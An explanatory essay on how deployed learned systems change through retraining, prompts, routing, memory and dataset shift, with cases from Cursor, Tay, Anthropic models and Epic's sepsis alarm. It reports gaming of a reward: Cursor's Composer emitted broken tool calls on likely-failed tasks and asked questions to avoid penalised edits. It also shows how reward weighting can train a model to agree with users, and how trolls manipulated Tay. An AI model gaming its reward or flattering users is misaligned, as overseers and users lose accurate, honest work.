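# Learned systems that change after deployment: why operators may not understand what they run, and who answers for it

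## What does an operator run when it runs a learned system?

A learned system is software whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to data, not only on rules a person wrote. Spam filters, credit scores, translation services and chatbots such as ChatGPT are learned systems. The organisation that runs one, such as a bank or hospital, is its operator. When an ordinary program makes a decision, the operator can have someone read the code and find the line that caused it. A learned system often has no such line, and its behaviour can change after release. That makes it hard for the operator to know what it is running and for everyone else to settle who should answer for harm the system causes.

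### Rules from people, numbers from data

Consider an invented example in which a bank decides on loans by looking only at the applicant's income. In a hand-written program, a person picks the cut-off, say 35,000, and the code accepts anyone who earns at least that much. The bank can tell an applicant who earns 33,000 that it refused the loan because someone set the cut-off at 35,000.

In the learned version the programmer writes a procedure for finding the cut-off instead. The code looks through the bank's past loans, takes the highest income that defaulted and the lowest income that repaid, and sets the cut-off θ midway between them:

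θ = (highest income that defaulted + lowest income that repaid) / 2

Two banks install this code, and each runs it on its own records.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Cut-off θ | Applicant earning 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 20, 28 | 32, 50 | (28 + 32) / 2 = 30 | accepted |
| Bank B | 25, 42 | 48, 60 | (42 + 48) / 2 = 45 | refused |

The same person gets a loan from one bank and is refused by the other, though both banks run the same code. To explain the refusal, an auditor would therefore need Bank B's records, in particular the record of the borrower on 42 who defaulted.

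The data only partly determines the cut-off, though. Any value between 28 and 32 sorts Bank A's four old loans perfectly, and nothing in the records favours 30 over 31.5. The programmer decided to split the gap down the middle, and because of that decision an applicant on 31 gets a loan, who would be refused if the cut-off were 31.5. Even in this tiny case, the system's behaviour comes from both past examples and a human choice about how to fill the gaps between them.

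Andrej Karpathy (2017), in *Software 2.0*, described the same division in neural networks, the type of learned system behind today's chatbots. He wrote that a typical network, to a first approximation, repeats two operations many times, multiplying by a table of numbers and setting negative results to zero. The numbers in those tables are the weights, also called parameters, and they play the role of θ in the loan example. People write the skeleton of the network and choose the data, and training fills in the weights. Karpathy compared training to compiling, the step that turns a programmer's source code into a file the computer can run, with the dataset as a large part of the source code. When a network fails on some rare case, its makers add more examples of that case and train again instead of rewriting a line of code.

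The analogy shows well who does what, but it makes training look more reliable than it is. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the source code, whereas training only has to produce weights that do well on the examples. How the system handles cases between and beyond those examples depends on details like the midpoint rule, and nobody may have realized that choosing this rule meant making a decision about applicants on 31.

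Learned systems have also grown since 2017, when Karpathy could speak of networks with millions of weights. Most developers keep their data private, but the *K2-Horizon* (2026) report, from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, accompanies six language models whose weights, training data and code are public, so outsiders can compare their sizes. The largest model has about 379 billion weights, which fill 758 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The pretraining data for the family takes up 21.6 terabytes, and the code is in 17 repositories. Anyone can download all of it, but someone who read only the code would learn about as little as an applicant at Bank B learns from reading the midpoint rule.

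### How a language model gets its weights

A language model takes in text and produces more text one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Developers train these models in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model starts with weights that encode nothing useful. The training program shows it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The largest *K2-Horizon* model went through 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Roughly 10 trillion tokens in the family's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that the developers' software generated them rather than people. The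 model then went through a further 1.9 trillion tokens in a stage that the developers call mid-training, which used more carefully chosen material, with more long documents and examples of software agents at work.

A pretrained model continues text. It does not reliably answer questions, because plenty of text on the internet follows a question with another question. Supervised fine-tuning deals with this by training the model on examples of good responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how the company trains ChatGPT's models, describes these examples as ideal responses written by humans or existing models.

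In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, and the training program scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores usually come from several reward signals. OpenAI says it wants its signals to capture qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written guidelines, and whether users like it. The company adds that the set of signals "and their relative weighting" shapes the model's final behaviour.

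The post gives no formula, but the simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum. An invented example shows how much can depend on the weights. A user has made a mistake. Response P corrects it and scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for user approval. Response Q politely goes along with it and scores 0.5 for accuracy and 0.9 for user approval.

| Weighting | Response P (corrects) | Response Q (agrees) | Training favours |
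|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 accuracy, 0.2 approval | 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78 | 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58 | P |
| 0.4 accuracy, 0.6 approval | 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54 | 0.20 + 0.54 = 0.74 | Q |

Each response has the same scores in both rows, but the different weightings push the model towards opposite habits. A model can therefore learn to agree with users without anyone writing an instruction to do so.

The usual order is pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, but developers can change it. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another fully open model trained in this order, with extra steps for long documents and for learning from preferences between pairs of answers. For its largest model, the *K2-Horizon* team instead took the mid-trained weights and ran reinforcement learning five separate times, to get one specialist each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific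 reasoning and following instructions. It then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes, and did the supervised fine-tuning last, to repair weaknesses in the merged model.

### What surrounds the weights

When training ends, the developer has a very large file of numbers. Customers use a larger product built around that file. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how companies disclose changes to their AI products, divides such a product into three layers: the model itself, the system around it, and the surface through which people reach it, such as a chat website or a programming interface (API). Most of the parts an operator can change are in the middle layer.

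The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It is written in ordinary prose, and it can greatly affect how the model behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test on harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time through the API with no system prompt, and 99.53% of the time on claude.ai, the company's chat website, with a near-final version of the prompt that customers would get. Failures dropped from about 53 in a thousand to about 5 with the same weights, but refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects rose from zero to 0.34%.

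Retrieved text is material that a search step finds and gives to the model along with the question, such as a passage from an airline's refund policy. The weights reflect only the training data, which for Fable 5.1 stops at June 2026 and probably never included an airline's internal documents. Memory works similarly, but the text comes from earlier sessions with the same user or on the same task. When Anthropic launched the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described letting the model keep notes in a file while playing the card game *Slay the Spire*. The notes improved its play three times as much as they improved the play of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. How much memory helps evidently depends on the weights, so an operator can't judge the parts separately and add up the results.

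Tools let a model do things other than write, such as run a calculation, search the web or change a booking. They also affect how good its answers are. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them.

Other parts of the system decide whether the main model answers at all. Anthropic describes safety classifiers as "separate AI systems" that look for signs of misuse. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user got a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Sending requests to different models is called routing, and safety is only one reason for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a product with a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that chose between them based on the type and difficulty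 of the conversation. Smaller versions took over once a user reached the usage limit, so the name "GPT-5" did not identify which model had answered.

Conversely, two products can run on the same weights, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do. Fable is on general sale with extra safeguards. Mythos has some of those safeguards relaxed, and Anthropic provides it directly only to people and organisations it has vetted. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and scientific computing tasks, Anthropic measured 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is about two standard errors of the difference and is probably real. A plausible cause is that the safeguards sometimes intervene in legitimate work.

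### The same thing in symbols

A compact notation helps to keep these parts separate:

y ~ p_θ(y | s, r, m, x)

Here θ is the weights, s the system prompt, r the retrieved text, m the memory, x the user's input and y the output. The bar means "given" and the ~ means "drawn from". The weights define a probability for every possible output, given the four pieces of text on the right, and the system draws one output according to those probabilities. It does so token by token, with each new token depending on those before it:

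p_θ(y | s, r, m, x) = p_θ(y₁ | s, r, m, x) × p_θ(y₂ | y₁, s, r, m, x) × …

The system literally draws its answer at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose the correct answer to a question has probability 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1 (these figures are also invented). If a thousand people ask the question in the same words, with everything else equal, about a hundred of them will get the wrong answer. An operator who tried the question once before launch most likely saw the right one. Operators can often reduce this randomness with a setting usually called temperature. The loan program is the extreme case, where s, r and m are empty and a single answer has all the probability.

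The formula covers one model answering once, so it leaves out the other parts of the system. Before the model runs, a router or safety classifier selects which θ to use. Fable 5 normally used Fable's weights, but it used Opus 4.8's when a classifier fired. When the model uses a tool, it writes a request, the tool returns text that is added to r, and the model runs again.

In this notation, "we use the same model as before" describes only θ, the weights. It doesn't specify s, r, m or x, and any of the parts, including θ, may change later. Even a full copy of θ would not tell an operator what the system will do, because nobody can determine its behaviour simply by reading the weights.

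### Developer, operator, user

Three roles recur in arguments about these systems. The developer trains the model. The operator runs the system and can change its settings or switch it off. The user types a question or is the person the system makes a decision about. One company can hold two of these roles, as OpenAI does by both developing and operating ChatGPT.

Anthropic and OpenAI use different words for a firm that builds a product on their models, which causes confusion. Anthropic refers to "the operators who build on our API" when presenting the document that sets out how Claude should behave. OpenAI, writing about its equivalent, the Model Spec, uses "developer" for roughly what Anthropic calls an operator. OpenAI also sets some rules that neither the developer nor the user can override, so an operator runs a system that contains instructions it did not write and cannot remove.

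Operators often get access to a developer's model through a host, a cloud company that keeps the weights on its machines and charges for access. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven hosts, including AWS Bedrock and Azure OpenAI. A host may serve a compressed copy of the weights to save memory. The *K2-Horizon* team itself published 23 compressed builds of its six models.

A hypothetical hospital puts an assistant on its website to answer patients' questions before surgery. It buys the assistant from a medical software vendor. The vendor rents the model from a cloud host, and the host serves weights that an AI developer trained.

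| Part | Who sets it |
|---|---|
| Weights (θ) | Developer; the host chooses which copy to serve |
| Safety classifiers and routing | Developer |
| System prompt (s) | Vendor, with one paragraph from the hospital |
| Retrieved text (r) | Hospital writes the leaflets; vendor runs the search |
| Memory (m) | Vendor's database of earlier chats |
| Question (x) | Patient |

A patient asks a hospital's AI assistant whether to stop taking a blood thinner before an operation. The hospital's leaflet tells patients to ask the surgical team, but the assistant tells the patient to stop three days before. The vendor's search step may have fetched the leaflet for a different operation, or the vendor's prompt may ask for short, confident answers. The search may also have fetched the right leaflet, and the model may have instead repeated something common in its training data. Or random sampling could have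 produced an answer that the system gives only once in a hundred times.

The hospital is the operator here, in the sense that it made the assistant available to patients and can take it down, though Anthropic would call the vendor the operator. The hospital can also rewrite its leaflets and its one paragraph of the prompt. It has to ask the vendor for any other change, and if the problem is in the weights, the vendor has to ask the developer.

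## What can be altered after release?

Each symbol in the formula y ~ p_θ(y | s, r, m, x) stands for something that can change while a system is in service. Developers retrain θ, operators rewrite s, and the memory m can fill up without any staff touching it. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of adapting an existing model along six dimensions. The two that matter most to an operator are what changes and how long the change lasts. The table shows both for the most common alterations, along with who usually makes them.

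| Alteration | Who makes it | Do the weights move? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in use | A program that the developer set up, from users' data | Yes | Builds up with each update |
| Retraining or replacement | Developer, or an operator that trains its own model | Yes | Until the next version |
| Compressed copy | Developer or host | Yes, through rounding | Until someone swaps the copy |
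| System prompt, retrieved documents | Operator or vendor, sometimes the developer | No | Until someone edits them |
| Routing, safety classifiers | Developer or operator | No, but a different model may answer | Until someone changes the settings |
| Computing effort | Developer, operator or user | No | One request, or until the default changes |
| Memory | The running system, from earlier sessions | No | Until someone deletes it |

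Afdideh and colleagues leave safety classifiers and other output filters out of their scheme, because a filter changes neither the model nor its input. They add that regulators may still care about filters. Operators should too, since a new filter can make a system refuse a request it previously answered.

### Learning in use

In online learning, a program adjusts the weights while people are using the system. The usual rule, for a single weight w, is

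w ← w − η∇ℓ

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the system was on the latest example. The gradient ∇ℓ is the rate at which the loss rises as w rises. An engineer chooses the learning rate η, which sets the size of the step. The minus sign makes w move in the direction that reduces the loss.

Consider an invented spam filter that blocks every message containing the word "invoice" once the weight for that word goes above 0.60. The weight is 0.50 and the learning rate is 0.1. A user reports a message that got through, and the gradient for that example is −2:

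0.50 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.70

The filter now blocks every message that mentions an invoice, including genuine ones, for all users. The user only wanted to get rid of one message, and no engineer decided to block invoices. With a learning rate of 0.01, the same report would have moved the weight to 0.52, and crossing the threshold would have taken six reports if the gradient stayed at −2. The engineer who chose the learning rate therefore decided how many reports it takes to change the filter, perhaps without realizing it.

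Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, does this on a large scale. Its Tab model guesses a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

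0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training pushes the model to speak up when p is above 25% and to stay quiet otherwise. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and collect the data for the next step. The model that came out of this made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor converts billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it if it has not become noticeably worse. Composer learned two unwanted behaviors. Cursor had been discarding examples with an invalid tool call, so a broken call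 never received a bad score, and Composer learned to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward never penalized it for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff corrected the reward in both cases. Because each update pools so many interactions, a single Composer user has far less influence than the user who reported the invoice.

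### How much did Tay learn?

The most famous case of learning in use may have involved less learning than its reputation suggests. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it down about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and sexist messages and denied the Holocaust. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) called Tay an experiment in real-time machine learning, and Microsoft's statement linked the inappropriate replies to learning.

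The Verge searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copied from users (the AI Incident Database preserves the report). Anyone could make Tay repeat a sentence by telling it to "repeat after me," which requires no change to the weights.

*IEEE Spectrum* later reported that Microsoft had built in the repeat function and that trolls from the message board 4chan worked together to exploit it. Tay also absorbed some of their language and used it unprompted, according to the article. For example, when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler.

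flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a blog post, makes the case that Tay repeated and did not learn, and that a couple of illogical replies among nearly 100,000 tweets are thin evidence of anything else. It's a fair point about the evidence, though it doesn't rule learning out. A model could produce the Gervais sentence because of what trolls had typed that day or because of something in its original training data. To tell which, Microsoft would have had to put the same question to a copy of Tay that had never been online. The answer affects who caused the harm: programmers write a repeat function and can remove it, but when a system learns in use, its users supply part of what determines its behaviour.

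### Do today's language models learn from their users?

The weights of deployed language models mostly stay fixed between updates by the provider. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the current generation of language models as largely static. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) says that providers update deployed models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation. Jain presented Cursor as unusual because most other providers release a named model every few months. These are descriptions by people in the field, not audits, and outsiders can't inspect the weights of a closed model. Still, people at a large developer and at a smaller company with a different method give the same account.

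Within a session, a model can use whatever the user has told it, but it loses that information when the session ends. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people cannot form new long-term memories. The conversation may still affect the weights later if the developer includes it in the training data for the next release.

One reason to keep the weights fixed is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns a new task can get much worse at the old ones. An invented model with one weight shows how this happens. Its loss is (w − 1)² on the old task and (w − 3)² on the new one. After training on the old task, w = 1 and the old loss is 0. The developer then trains the model on the new task alone, with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is 2(1 − 3) = −4, so the first step takes w to 1.4. Further steps bring w close to 3, where the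 new loss is almost 0 and the old loss has risen to almost 4. The update rule does nothing to limit the old loss, because ℓ measures only the new examples.

Training on both tasks together would bring this model to w = 2, with a loss of 1 on each. A real network has billions of weights and can often do both tasks well, but its training has to take the old task into account. Developers can mix old examples into the new data, penalize changes to weights important to the old task, or freeze most of the weights and train only a small part. Freezing more weights doesn't fully solve the problem, because it also limits what the model can learn.

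Goemans and colleagues warn that a model that keeps learning could drift into unsafe behaviour because it forgets its safety training or because malicious users feed it bad data.

After release, a model accumulates benchmark reports, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes an external sign-off, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, those documents no longer describe the model in use. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats this as a bigger obstacle to changing a released model than the cost of computing. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning while the released file stays the same, but one of the eight steps in its argument remains unresolved.

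Researchers are also trying to get round the fixed weights with test-time training, in which a program updates a small subset of the weights while the model processes text. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, uses weights that existing models contain, so a developer could add the method without retraining from scratch. Afdideh and colleagues class test-time adaptation as transient, because the system restores the original weights afterwards.

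The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. However, the model withdrew its edit in five of the eight reported sessions, and every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build up. The newspaper found no independent replication.

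### Retraining and replacement

For most systems, the weights change when a developer retrains or replaces the model. Afdideh and colleagues list the usual triggers: a fixed schedule, falling performance, a detected shift in the data, a change earlier in the data pipeline, or a manager's decision. They separate planned updates from unplanned ones, such as emergency patches, because an operator can prepare tests in advance for a planned update.

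Retraining involves choices that decide individual cases, though it can look like routine maintenance. Suppose Bank A from the loan example retrains after a year, with four more loans on record. Borrowers earning 24 and 36 defaulted, and those earning 42 and 55 repaid.

| Records used | Highest default | Lowest repayment | Cut-off θ | Applicant earning 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year only | 28 | 32 | 30 | accepted |
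| Both years | 36 | 32 | 34 | accepted |
| Second year only | 36 | 42 | 39 | refused |

The code is the same in every row, but whether the applicant on 35 gets a loan depends on how far back the bank looks. The older records might be out of date, or the second year might have been a fluke, and the bank can't tell which from eight loans.

Developers of language models face the same choice at a larger scale. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) points out that continuing from existing weights takes much less computing than training from scratch. If a developer does train from scratch, the new version may share only its name with the old one. Customers often connect through an alias, a stable product name that can point to different versions. They can therefore receive a replacement without doing anything, and developers do not always announce it.

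An operator that only wants a model to know about recent events could have it retrieve documents instead of training it further. Inc. Russia reported that Synapse, a method from Georgia Tech, trains an existing model on artificial news articles and questions. The researchers tested it on invented future elections, football results and typhoons, so that no model could have seen the answers. Google's open model Gemma 3 scored 79.07% with Synapse and 53.73% with an alternative method. But the updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and ordinary search did better on those.

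### Different behaviour from the same weights

An operator can change a system a great deal without retraining the model. The system prompt, which made such a difference in Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1, is text that someone can rewrite in an afternoon. Retrieved documents are even easier to change by accident. If a hospital employee uploads a new leaflet, the assistant's answers may change the same day, though the employee may not know that the assistant uses the leaflets. Afdideh and colleagues call standing prompts and document collections "version-persistent", and treat an update to either as a change to the system even though the model is the same. By that standard, the hospital needs a record of each leaflet and the dates when the assistant used it.

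If a developer makes a safety classifier more sensitive, more requests go to the fallback model. Some users then get answers from a different model, even though neither model's weights have changed.

Numerical precision is a borderline case. A host that compresses a model to save memory does no training, but replaces the weights with rounded copies. At four bits, each weight can take only 16 values. Suppose these run from −1 to 0.875 in steps of 0.125, and the spam filter's weight for "invoice" is 0.58. It rounds to 0.625, above the threshold of 0.60, so the filter starts blocking invoices. In a large network, most rounding errors are small and many cancel out, but a decision close to a threshold can still change.

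Computing effort can matter just as much. Suppose that a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time, and that a reliable checker can recognise a correct answer. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

The product now solves 83% of the problems, although the model itself is no better. Goemans and colleagues give a real example in which DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, the stronger model overall, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A developer that cuts the default effort to save money can likewise make its product worse without changing the model's weights.

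Adding tools can extend what a model can do without changing the model itself. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. A developer that had tested the model without those tools could easily have missed this ability.

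### Memory and accumulated context

A system with memory can change even when its developer and operator change nothing. Two copies with identical weights can behave differently if their memories hold different notes.

Suppose that two clinics run the hospital's assistant with the same weights, prompt and leaflets. At the first clinic, a nurse mentions that one surgeon's patients stop a certain tablet five days before their operations. The system saves a shorter note: "patients stop the tablet five days before". A week later a patient of another surgeon asks about the tablet. The first clinic's copy replies with the five-day rule, and the second clinic's copy refers the patient to the surgical team. In symbols, with m₁ and m₂ for the two memories,

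p_θ(y | s, r, m₁, x) ≠ p_θ(y | s, r, m₂, x)

*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) lists four ways useful information can fail to help a model: it is unavailable, something distorts it, the system selects the wrong part, or the model ignores it. The clinic's problem is distortion, since the note left out the surgeon's name. The developer could test θ for weeks and never find this mistake, because it exists only in one clinic's database.

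*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts a system as learning if it saves information during use so that earlier inputs affect its later behaviour, whether it stores that information in the weights or in some other "writable" state. A company can therefore truthfully say that its model does not learn from users, even though the product built around the model does.

Memory often helps, but not reliably. *Learning on the Job* (2026) compares how agents with frozen weights perform on the same tasks with and without a memory of feedback from earlier work. On one task, Mistral Large failed all four attempts without the memory and succeeded in three of four with it. On another, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded once without the memory and never with it, although one success in four could easily be luck.

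An operator can delete a bad note far more easily than a developer can train a habit out of a model. But someone at the first clinic has to notice the wrong advice and find the note behind it. Clearing the whole memory would be quicker, but it would also delete every correct note and change the assistant's behaviour again.

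## How can behaviour change when nobody has altered the system?

A system can start making more mistakes even when its weights, prompt, documents and memory all stay the same. If a hospital's patients change, or its laboratory starts delivering results later, a program that was usually right last year may now often be wrong. Such a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives is called dataset shift.

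Dataset shift doesn't affect how the program responds to any one record. An operator can check this by running last year's records through the system again. If the answers differ, the system itself has changed, or it answers partly at random. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical systems degrade, describes a case in which researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. The review counts this as drift, but the questions were the same, so a change in patients can't be the reason. Either OpenAI had changed the model or the random sampling had produced different answers.

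### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the record the system receives about a patient, with details such as age, temperature and blood results, and let y be the patient's true condition. (In the earlier formula, y was the system's output.) P(x) describes how common each kind of record is, P(y) how common each condition is, and P(y|x) how likely a condition is in patients with a given record. Any of the three can change, and *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives hospital examples of each.

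In covariate shift, the inputs P(x) change, for instance when a city hospital takes over rural practices and begins to see different patients. A given record may still indicate the same risk as before, but the model may handle the new patients' records badly because it saw few like them in training. In label shift, the outcome rates P(y) change, for instance because one type of pneumonia becomes rarer. In concept drift, P(y|x) changes, so the same record indicates a different risk. Statins caused concept drift in models of heart disease by lowering the risk of patients whose other details were the same as before.

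These shifts often come together, because

P(y) = Σ P(y|x) P(x)

where the sum runs over all possible records. If the outcome rate changes, at least one of the other two must have changed as well.

A change in the outcome rate alone can do a lot of damage. For example, a hypothetical alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has a sensitivity of 80%, so it goes off for 80% of the patients who have sepsis. Its specificity is 90%, so it stays silent for 90% of those who don't. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients.

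| | 10% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| True alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 80 / 170 = 47% | 16 / 114 = 14% |

With π for the share of patients who have sepsis, the last row is

0.8π / (0.8π + 0.1(1 − π))

The vendor could truthfully advertise the same sensitivity and specificity in both columns. But nearly half of the alarms used to be real, and nurses now have to answer seven to find one patient with sepsis, so they may respond more slowly.

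Real alarms show the same effect. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a maker of health record software, on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. At the thresholds that gave 60% sensitivity, specificity was 96% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 88% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet only 20% of MetroHealth's alarms were true, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis occurred in 1.8% of encounters at MetroHealth and 6.4% in Oregon. The threshold needed for that sensitivity ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.

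### What went wrong with Epic's first sepsis model?

The first version of Epic's sepsis model is a well-known case of a medical system doing worse in practice than its developer reported. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843, or 12%, involved sepsis.

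Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUROC of 0.63 among Michigan Medicine patients. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's documentation and related studies had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

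The 2021 study didn't measure change over time, so it is weak evidence that the model had got worse. Epic and the Michigan researchers also counted sepsis cases differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise. Wong, Currey and colleagues add that the first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alarm that relies on the order may come too late to be much help. The study is still good evidence that a hospital should test a model on its own patients before trusting it.

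The COVID-19 pandemic is a clearer case of shift. Michigan switched off the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital committee responsible, attribute the "spurious alerting" to a change in the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. A patient with a fever was now much more likely to have a virus, so P(y|x) had changed.

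*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between the third week before each hospital's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, partly because hospitals cancelled planned surgery. The patients who remained were sicker, which would raise the share even if the model worked perfectly.

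Cancellations can't explain the whole rise. If none of the patients who stayed away would have set off an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have been 14% of the smaller patient total. The actual number was 1,363, so the remaining patients, including the new ones with COVID-19, set off far more alerts than before. But the researchers didn't check how many of the alerts were correct, and many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill. Staff had more alarms to deal with, but the claim that the extra ones were spurious rests on the judgement of the people at Michigan.

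### Four systems left alone

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release, during which nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds. The study measured AUROC and calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk turn out to have the condition. A calibration slope below the ideal of 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

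| System | AUROC: before release / first 6 months / later | Calibration slope: before release / first 6 months / later |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.78 | 1.01 / 0.88 / 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.86 / 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 1.02 / 0.93 / 0.85 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 0.95 / 0.89 |

In the first six months the sepsis system still ranked patients almost as well as before, but its percentages were already unreliable. The later slope of 0.69 came with an intercept of −0.41. If Kopanitsa fitted the two together, as is common, then

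log-odds of actual risk = −0.41 + 0.69 × log-odds of predicted risk

and a patient with a predicted risk of 80% really had a risk of about 63%. A hospital that monitored only the ranking would have missed most of this. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes the same pattern in models of acute kidney injury over nine years.

The decline tracked changes in the records more closely than changes in the patients. In a regression on the sepsis system's calibration slope, missing inputs had a standardised coefficient of −0.38, compared with −0.16 for changes in how common sepsis was and −0.04 for changes in demographics, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Increasingly, recent vital signs were absent or laboratory results were still pending when the model ran. Kopanitsa acknowledges that these are only correlations and cautions that they don't make changes in the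 patients irrelevant. But they point to an easily overlooked form of covariate shift, in which P(x) changes because staff fill in the records differently.

Hospitals tend to release models that did well in testing, and some of them did well by luck, so a small drop afterwards is normal. Luck doesn't explain why all four kept declining after the sixth month. But the study comes from a single organisation, and the systems are anonymous, so outsiders can't check them. It also excluded any system that staff had retrained, so it can't show how systems fare when they are well maintained.

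Estimates from elsewhere vary with the task. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and gave false alarms for seven more of the 89 without. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites Vela and colleagues, who found that performance degraded in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. It warns that this doesn't mean 91% of the tools in any one field will get worse.

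### Predictions that change what they predict

In all these cases the world changed independently of the system, but a system can also cause the shift. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call a prediction's influence on the thing it predicts "performativity", and point out that in machine learning it often appears as a shift in the data. This influence can make a prediction self-fulfilling or self-negating. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo and colleagues began the study of such predictions in machine learning in 2020.

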